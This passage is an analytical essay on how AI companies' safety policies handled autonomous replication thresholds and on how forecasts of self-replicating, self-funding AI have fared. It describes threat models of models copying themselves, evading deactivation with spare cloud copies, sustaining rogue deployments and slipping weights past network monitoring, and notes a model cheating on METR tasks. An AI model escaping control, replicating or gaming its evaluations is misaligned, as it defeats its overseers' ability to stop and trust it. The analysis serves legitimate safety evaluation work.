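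OpenAI's policy still counts unreliability as a reason for reassurance. If a model becomes dangerous in a tracked category, OpenAI may argue that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously and so won't cause the harm by itself. This argument weakens as models get better at recovering from errors, but the policy sets no level of error recovery at which OpenAI must stop using it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for "loss of control", a broader heading that could include replication.

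### Expert help and time horizons

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how much expert help a model needs to complete a task. This is a more detailed warning sign than pass or fail. A drop in the help needed from one model to the next would give a warning before any model succeeds alone, and the measure also shows which stage is holding the models back. However, experts have to work through each failure.

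METR relies on general software tasks instead. In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR named rogue replication and automated AI research as the two main precursors to an AI takeover. It assessed both from the model's time horizon on these tasks, without a separate replication test. In a pessimistic projection, the horizon reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and most other projections of this kind stayed below 20 hours. METR considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for either danger.

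METR considered that figure safe, so the level it would consider dangerous must be higher. METR also allowed for unreliability. It expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so agents would still fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks. It added that agents usually do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks.

Within months, models had reached the range where this measure stops working. METR could not rule out a time horizon above 20 hours for Opus 4.6, and it had no way to tell when a model passed 20 hours because its tasks don't give reliable measurements above 16.

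For GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR also calculated a time horizon that excluded the runs in which the model cheated. The result was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of its estimates robust, so it relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but gave no separate verdict on rogue replication.

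By then METR had begun to assess whole companies, in the Frontier Risk Report on rogue deployments. METR considers repeated assessments like this much more promising for risks from misaligned models than testing each model at release. Such assessments can cover strategic judgement and how well a company supervises its agents, which a time horizon can't measure. But they depend on access that companies control. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

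### The case for dropping the thresholds

Anthropic was probably right that its first threshold was too low. By Ord's half-life formula, a model that succeeds one time in ten has a 50% horizon of 36 minutes if the task takes two hours, and 2 hours 24 minutes if it takes eight. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, so if Anthropic's tasks were about as hard as METR's, the leading models reached the 2023 threshold by the end of 2025. Yet METR judged in November that even agents with a 20-hour horizon, more than eight times the longer of those two estimates, would fall short of rogue replication.

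Other dangers also arrived first and led to the safeguards that replication was supposed to trigger. By 2026 Anthropic had ASL-3 protections in place, which its policy ties to chemical and biological weapons. Better protection of the weights makes it harder for a thief to launch a replicator, but filters that block questions about weapons don't stop an agent from renting a server.

Another argument is that general autonomy is a better measure than replication, because one set of tasks can be used to detect several dangers. This works only if the general threshold is easier to reach than replication itself, which was probably true of Anthropic's two-to-eight-hour checkpoint but probably isn't true of its current research threshold. A model reaches the current threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or by helping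 to double the pace of AI progress. An agent that covers its computing costs with small programming jobs needs to do neither, so it could become self-supporting long before it reached the research threshold.

### The case against

Critics objected to each change at the time. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a response to the 2024 version, complained that the policy no longer addressed the risk that a model might copy itself out of the company and now covered only security against theft. In the discussion below it, readers disagreed over whether Anthropic had quietly reinterpreted its original threshold. A later test report had called the same pass mark a "yellow line", an early warning that comes before the threshold. One reader concluded that Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy but might have chosen a bad early-warning test.

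Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that in its latest evaluations it had replaced the placeholder tasks with tests it thought were stronger, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. It also found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, which can make a model look safer than it is.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, made a similar objection to OpenAI's change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He agreed that replication was a distinct threat but rejected the claim that it was too immature to track. RepliBench had come out the same week, and he took it to show that models were close to replicating. That overstates the evidence, because RepliBench tests the stages separately, but it does show that evaluators could already measure much of what replication requires. Critics were divided,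 and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the new research categories seemed good.

The policies became looser while scores rose on AISI's self-replication tests and in Palisade's experiment. Anthropic dropped its checkpoint the same month it released Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded in 81% of its runs for Palisade. That result appeared three months later, so Anthropic can't have relied on it, and it doesn't show that a model could survive in the real world. But this kind of progress is supposed to trigger an early warning, before a model can do every step of autonomous replication.

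Anthropic's 2024 explanation was that replication abilities "at the levels we initially considered" did not require ASL-3. That is a good reason to raise the threshold but a weak reason to have no threshold at all. Anthropic had already sketched a higher threshold in its 2023 description of real-world replication, and it could have developed a test for that.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* leaves open whether the 2026 rewrite will do more good than harm, since that depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. It argues that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. This is a fair point about promises to pause or add expensive safeguards, but it is less convincing about measurement, since a company can publish the results of a replication test without promising to stop if a model passes.

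None of these policies specified a test in which an agent has to cover its own costs and keep running for weeks. OpenAI's 2023 Critical level described a model that could "profitably survive", but set no test for it. Model charges for such a test would be modest, since the freelance agent in the earlier budget cost at most $2,580 a month. The length of the test is a bigger problem, because a company would have to delay a release by at least a month or publish the result after the model was already in use.

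## How did forecasts of autonomous replication and self-funding AI fare?

Safety policies set thresholds by guessing which ability will come before the danger. Some people have also predicted when the danger itself will arrive, or when an AI will earn enough to pay its own running costs. A few of the predicted dates have now passed.

Scoring a forecast requires its date, the exact event predicted, the skill the forecaster reasoned from, and a verdict. Verdicts here are as of 5 December 2026. A forecast is met if the event happened in time, missed if the deadline passed without it, partly met if a separable part of it happened, and not yet due if there is still time. Where the wording has a weak and a strong reading, each gets its own verdict, because otherwise forecasters could avoid ever being wrong by choosing their words carefully.

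### A million dollars from online retail

Suleyman (2023), a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, made the clearest forecast about money. *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* suggested giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The AI would have to design products, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run the advertising, though a person could still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the contracts. On 14 July 2023, Suleyman wrote that something like this "could be as little as two years away", or as early as July 2025.

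Suleyman based his forecast partly on advances in text and image generation and on programs such as AutoGPT, an early harness that could link tasks together. He also considered reliability, noting that AI still couldn't fit many goals and subgoals into one plan or keep a reliable memory. He was more accurate about these obstacles than about the date. Memory was still causing trouble in 2026, as Mona's duplicate orders for the Stockholm café showed.

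No AI is publicly known to have passed Suleyman's test of turning $100,000 into $1 million in a few months. In June 2025, a month before his earliest date, Anthropic reported that the office shop run by its Claude model was losing money. Luna, the agent in charge of Andon Market, later started with $100,000 and had more human help than Suleyman allowed, but its shop had made no profit by August 2026. This isn't a fair trial of his forecast, because a shop with a lease and staff has costs that a website avoids. The simulated vending business is closer to his test in some ways, and GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into $15,515 there in a year. But passing the test would take a profit of $900,000, about 60 times what Astra made, in a few months instead of twelve.

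Whether Suleyman's forecast was wrong depends on how two phrases are read. "Could be as little as" gives an earliest date, so the lack of a success by 2026 doesn't contradict it. If he meant that an AI would probably pass by mid-2025, the forecast was wrong. "Make $1 million" is also unclear. If it means sales, an agent could pass without making a profit, by selling $100,000 of goods at cost ten times over. But Suleyman wrote that a pass would be "a seismic moment for the world economy", which suggests he meant something harder.

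An AI may have made that much money in another way. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* relays a start-up founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. Luck is a poor explanation, because if every bet had been fair, no strategy could have had more than about a 1 in 57,000 chance of reaching $2 million. So either the AI found mispriced bets or the story is inaccurate. The blogger believes the claim, but it is second-hand and the founder has a company to promote.

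Trading profits wouldn't meet a test about retail, but they may matter more for a replicator, because a trader doesn't need to find customers, which the shops and fundraisers did badly. Trading would also let an agent support itself through forecasting, a prestigious skill, instead of errands. However, the account presumably belonged to the founder. Copies of a trading agent would also compete for the same mispriced bets, so their income wouldn't grow in proportion to their number.

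### Three forecasts in one interview

In April 2024, Ezra Klein interviewed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the New York Times podcast *The Ezra Klein Show*. Klein asked what kept existing models from arranging a birthday party for a five-year-old who loves dragons, including the cake, the room and the invitations (unofficial transcript, *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*).

Amodei's short answer was "not all that much". He recalled a text-only model from 2022 that could name the right website for booking a restaurant but could not visit it. Little seemed to separate such a model from acting in the world. That inference relied on how impressive the model was, and the gap turned out to be larger than it looked, as OpenAI's Operator still struggled to order groceries in 2025.

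But Amodei also said that long tasks easily run to 20 or 30 steps, and that mistakes become likely unless each step is right about 99.9% of the time. Over 30 steps, 99.9% accuracy per step gives a 97% chance of finishing without an error, 99% gives 74%, and 95% gives 21%. He guessed that agents would need one to four more generations of models to work really well, which he put at 3 to 24 months. The latest date in his forecast was therefore April 2026.

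The forecast was partly met. It did well on software, since by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. That same month, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the human score on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use. It is more doubtful that an agent could handle the birthday party. Mona opened its café in the month the forecast fell due and bought far too many napkins, which suggests that a parent would still want to check an agent's orders.

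Reliability of 99.9% per step is enough to organize a party but not to complete thousands of steps without corrections, which also helps explain why agents can become good assistants long before they can operate on their own.

Amodei's second forecast had no date. Klein suggested that coding agents would improve fastest because code gives quick feedback. Amodei agreed that they would advance "substantially faster" than agents that deal with the outside world or with people's preferences. He thought this distinction was a good way to separate what would happen in one to two years from what would take three to four. This forecast came true. In 2026, agents completed software projects that would take people weeks, while other agents ran a shop and a café at a loss.

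The third forecast made headlines. Klein asked when models would reach the higher levels of Anthropic's safety policy. Amodei thought ASL-3 could easily come in 2024 or 2025, and ASL-4 "anywhere from 2025 to 2028". In terms of autonomy, he described ASL-4 models as "pretty close to being able to replicate and survive in the wild". He based his forecast on a belief in exponential progress, not on any particular skill, and added that he could be wrong.

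Almost half of that range has passed. The forecast is not yet due, and it may never be clearly settled. ASL-4 also had a second trigger, models that greatly increase what a hostile state can do, so it could be reached without any replication. Anthropic would be the natural judge, but it has since dropped replication from its thresholds. Opus 4.6's 81% success rate in Palisade's copying test could support the claim that models are already "pretty close", but METR's finding that agents inside AI companies could not have kept a rogue deployment going against a determined effort to stop it could count against that claim.

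Forecasts like this tend to become more definite as people repeat them. This Week Health's *Anthropic CEO Says That by Next Year, AI Models Could Be Able* reproduces a headline from the news site Futurism that kept only the first year of Amodei's range and left out "pretty close". Anyone who read only the headline would think his forecast had failed by the end of 2025.

### Twenty-five per cent against one per cent

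Amodei gave no probability for his range. A year earlier, a group of forecasters had given probabilities for a more exact question. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Eleven were domain experts worried about the risk, and the rest were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The two groups spent eight weeks looking for events before 2100 that would change their minds.

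One of the best they found was whether ARC's evaluations team (now METR) or a similar project would conclude by 31 December 2030 that the leading models could devise effective strategies for replicating, acquire resources effectively, and evade deactivation when operating "in the wild". The median probability was 25% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics.

The sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Neither group's forecast came from studying a particular skill. The concerned group's forecast was also fairly unstable. Its median was 25%, but rose to 40% when the same people spent only about ten minutes on a nearly identical question. The sceptics' median was 1% both times.

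The sceptics said that real demonstrations would move them more than theory, and their forecasts were consistent with this. If the answer was yes, their median probability of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%, while the concerned group's would rise only from about 23% to 25%. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, because most of their disagreement was about what would happen after 2030.

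The question is not yet due, but it is possible to work out what would count as a win. A common measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score,

(f − o)²,

where f is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the answer is no | Score if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (concerned group) | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
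| 1% (sceptics) | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |

The two forecasts have the same expected score if the true chance is 13%, halfway between them. If the chance is higher, the concerned group should expect to score better. Given the four years left and how much agents have improved since 2023, models now look more than 13% likely to have these abilities by the deadline, though it is less clear that anyone will officially confirm it.

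Models have made uneven progress on the three conditions. AISI found leading models good at obtaining computing power, except where they had to pass identity checks. Evading deactivation is further off, and it could mean very different things. An evaluator might accept that an agent has done it if the agent keeps spare copies with several cloud hosts, so that deleting one doesn't stop it. It would be much harder for an agent to keep running in a guarded data centre while people search for it, and that might become possible only years later.

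The question's resolution also depends on what an evaluator concludes, so someone has to run the test. METR now puts more effort into assessing whole companies than into testing models for replication. The question might therefore resolve as no even if a model has all three abilities in 2030.

### What the betting markets show

Manifold is a prediction market where people bet play money on whether events will happen, and the price serves as a probability. One of its questions, *AI Warning Signs*, is whether an AI system will copy itself onto 50 or more devices before 2030. In early 2025 the probability was 82%. To count, the replication must continue without human control, and at least one copy must also copy itself. The AI may have escaped by accident, or somebody may have released it on purpose.

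Bettors gave an 82% chance to an event that sounds much like the one to which the superforecasters gave 1%. The wording may explain much of the difference. A worm that spreads to 50 badly protected machines and stops running the same day would satisfy the market's terms, even if it earned no money, didn't hide and had no evaluator certify its abilities. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested couldn't have reached 50 machines, because it ran on an isolated network with only 33 to attack.

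The event hasn't happened yet, but that is only weak evidence against the 82% forecast. If the risk were the same every year, 82% over five years would mean about 29% a year, and a roughly even chance that no replicator would appear by the end of 2026. At the same yearly risk, the chance over the remaining three years would be about 64%. Someone who has followed agents' progress since early 2025 would probably think the yearly risk has risen.

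Resolved questions are harder to find. Accrue, a site that lists prediction markets, shows a resolved one, with a price of 91%, on whether a language model would score higher on METR's tests before 2026 than a human can in two hours. That price is consistent with METR's own results, since GPT-5 reached a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, although a time horizon isn't quite the same as outscoring a person. The question concerned skill at technical tasks, so an agent could have met its threshold and still been unable to pay for a server.

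A companion question, about what the longest METR time horizon will be on 1 January 2027, may be hard to settle. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, about the most METR could measure without new tasks. METR has since added longer tasks, but a horizon measured on the new suite may not be comparable with the one people were betting on.

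The market closest to the topic of self-funding is a question listed by Accrue about bets on economically self-sufficient AI agents. In June 2026 it was still open and had seven traders. The market on 50 devices had 18, and the one on METR's tests had 11. Prices set by so few people reflect individual opinions more than the judgement of a crowd.

### A forecast that nothing would happen

In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR forecast that rogue replication was unlikely to become feasible over the following six months. It based this forecast mainly on time horizons.

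That forecast came true. METR's spring 2026 assessment found that agents could not run a robust rogue deployment even with an AI company's own machines.

METR's forecast was right even though agents improved about as fast as in its pessimistic projection. The forecast held because METR had left a large gap between the abilities it expected and those it thought dangerous.

A forecast of no change over six months is easy to get right. Someone who had repeated it every half-year since March 2023 would have been right seven times without knowing anything about AI, but would give no warning before the first time they were wrong. METR's version deserves more credit because it gave a figure, a 20-hour horizon, that would still be too low for danger. Readers could compare new models with that figure to see when the forecast would soon stop being reassuring.

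### Two deadlines at the end of 2026

The most recent forecast is from Zhou and Freeman. They wrote on 12 October 2026 that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance in the simplified spreading test by the end of the year if they keep improving at their historical rate. They added that small replicators that carry their own weights "may be possible soon after". They reasoned that small models could already do many of the steps but lacked the reliability to string them together.

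The deadline is 26 days away, and no small model is publicly known to have reached that level. It will be hard to tell exactly when one has, because five trials give only a rough estimate. GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%, so a small model that succeeded in two of five would not be clearly worse. The "if" also makes the forecast harder to refute, because a miss would show that progress had slowed and not that the method was wrong.

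News reports made the projection sound stronger. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, reports that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year if the trend held. Zhou and Freeman had predicted only equal performance in a test where the machines needed no login, so a small model could meet their projection and still be unable to get into a real television box.

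Nolan keeps closer to the original and adds their estimate that the number of infected devices would double every few days. That is slow for malicious software, but at one doubling every three days, one infected device would still become about 1,000 in a month if nobody removed any and there were always more devices to infect.

In an online discussion in 2026, one participant made the bolder prediction that by the end of the year an agent would be replicating itself on the internet and people would be unable to eradicate it "despite our best efforts", though it would hardly affect anyone's daily life. Another participant expected much the same by July 2027, but doubted that anybody would make their best effort against something so harmless. If so, the prediction can't really be scored, because the agent's survival wouldn't show whether people's best efforts would have failed.

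### Has a replicator appeared outside tests?

Nobody has publicly documented a self-sustaining replicator outside a test. In August, Clark (2026) was still speculating about them in *Import AI 467*, where he wrote that research on AI worms shows how agents "might" come to live off other people's infrastructure and replicate beyond human control. He suggested that people may have to release their own agents to hunt them, like white blood cells. In October, Zhou and Freeman also treated small replicators as something yet to arrive.

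The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July come closest to a counterexample, but OpenAI was paying for them and they did not go on to support themselves elsewhere.

Agents that openly try to earn a living have also appeared, with poor results. In July 2026 Ord, who proposed the half-life model of agents' success rates, received an email from an agent on a platform where each agent has a budget of tokens and stops when it runs out. In its first 12 days the agent had published three essays, attracted 22 likes and earned nothing. Its balance of 5,163 tokens would last 31 days at about 168 a day, but the email's subject line gave 49 days. The discrepancy suggests that the agent kept poor track of its budget, though it might have copied an old figure or changed its spending. The email may also have been partly a publicity stunt by the platform's operators.

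The absence of a known case is stronger evidence against large replicators that copy their own weights than against agents that rent their model. Cybersecurity experts told Live Science that an intruder moving hundreds of gigabytes of model files around a monitored company network would probably create suspicious traffic. One of them, Watkins, thought it infeasible for now for a model as powerful as Mythos to replicate itself, because of the resources it would need. An agent that rents its model is much harder to spot, and one that did no obvious harm could run for months without anyone reporting it. One participant in the online discussion gave a 30% chance that something of this sort already existed on a small scale.

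### Too early and too late

Here are the forecasts together, with the strong reading of each where there are two.

| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Reasoned from | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman: an AI makes $1 million from $100,000 | July 2023 | July 2025 | Text and image generation, early agents | Missed |
| Amodei: agents work well over 20 to 30 steps | April 2024 | April 2026 | Accuracy per step, larger models | Partly met |
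| Amodei: coding agents improve faster than others | April 2024 | None | Quick feedback | Met |
| Amodei: models close to surviving in the wild | April 2024 | End of 2028 | General progress | Not yet due |
| Rosenberg and colleagues: evaluators find models able to replicate and evade shutdown (25% and 1%) | Spring 2023 | End of 2030 | General views about AI | Not yet due |
| *AI Warning Signs*: copies on 50 devices (82%) | Early 2025 | End of 2029 | Not stated | Not yet due |
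| METR: agents remain unable to sustain rogue replication | November 2025 | May 2026 | Time horizons | Met |
| Zhou and Freeman: small models match GLM-5.2 | October 2026 | End of 2026 | Trend in small models | Not yet due |

Only two of these forecasts concern replication or self-funding and have passed their deadlines. One was wrong, and the other, which predicted no change, was right. That is very little evidence for favouring either the optimists or the pessimists.

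The forecasts based on how impressive the models were came too early. On its strong reading, Suleyman's forecast is nearly 17 months overdue. Amodei saw only a thin barrier between talking about a restaurant and booking a table, but agents took roughly two years to cross it and still make mistakes such as buying too many napkins. Both men named reliability as the missing piece, but they expected it soon because everything else about the models was improving so fast.

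The opposite mistake is to take clumsy agents as proof that the danger is far away. It is harder to catch because people who make it seldom give a date, though the sceptics' 1% forecast, which runs to 2030, is an exception. Individual test results show how badly this inference can fail. In Palisade's experiment, Claude Opus 4 made a working copy in 6% of its runs, and Opus 4.5, released about six months later, did so in 16%. A straight line through those two results would have predicted about 21% for Opus 4.6, released three months after that, but it succeeded in 81% of its runs.

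Someone who counts only finished jobs may see almost no progress until late, even if an agent improves substantially at every stage of the work. Suppose a job has four stages and an agent gets through each of them half the time. It completes the job in 6% of its runs. If it gets through each stage 63% of the time, it completes the job in 16% of runs, and at 95% it completes 81%. These completion rates match Palisade's three results, although the real stages were not equally hard.

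The same multiplication explains why a very capable agent can be further from success than it looks. An agent that always passes three of the stages and passes the fourth 5% of the time will finish 5% of its runs, but a forecaster who has watched it pass the first three will expect far more. Pass rates for each stage would have helped both kinds of forecaster, but people who predicted from a general impression of the model, good or bad, didn't have them.

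Whether agents can get feedback on a task has been a better guide to their progress than how impressive or clumsy they seem. Amodei and Klein's point that agents would improve fastest where they could check their own work has held up for more than two years. By that reasoning, installing a model on a new machine should become reliable early because it is easy to check, as it did in Palisade's test. Finding customers and outlasting investigators should become reliable later. This reasoning helps forecast the order in which these abilities will arrive, but not the year.

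### How wording protects a forecast

Several of these forecasts would be hard to prove wrong at any date. "Could" is compatible with a probability of 5% or 60%, and "pretty close" has no agreed meaning. A forecast that begins with "if" can be proved wrong only if its condition is met, and people can dispute whether it was. Such wording isn't necessarily dishonest, and Amodei and Suleyman both stressed their uncertainty. But their listeners heard something firmer, and neither they nor their listeners can learn much from the outcome.

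Precise wording also has drawbacks. The market question about 50 devices is the easiest to score, because someone can count the devices, but we would learn little from a yes about whether an agent could support itself for a year. The question about what evaluators will conclude is much closer to the real worry, but it depends on evaluators checking, which they may not do.

A better question would be whether, by the end of 2028, an agent will pay all its own computing costs for 90 days with money it has earned, while nobody else supplies accounts, cash or repairs. A sponsor could test this in an open trial, using bank statements as evidence. Forecasters should give it a high probability now if they think the admired skills of agents are enough, and a low one if they think everyday errands are the obstacle. None of the forecasters above gave a number for anything similar.
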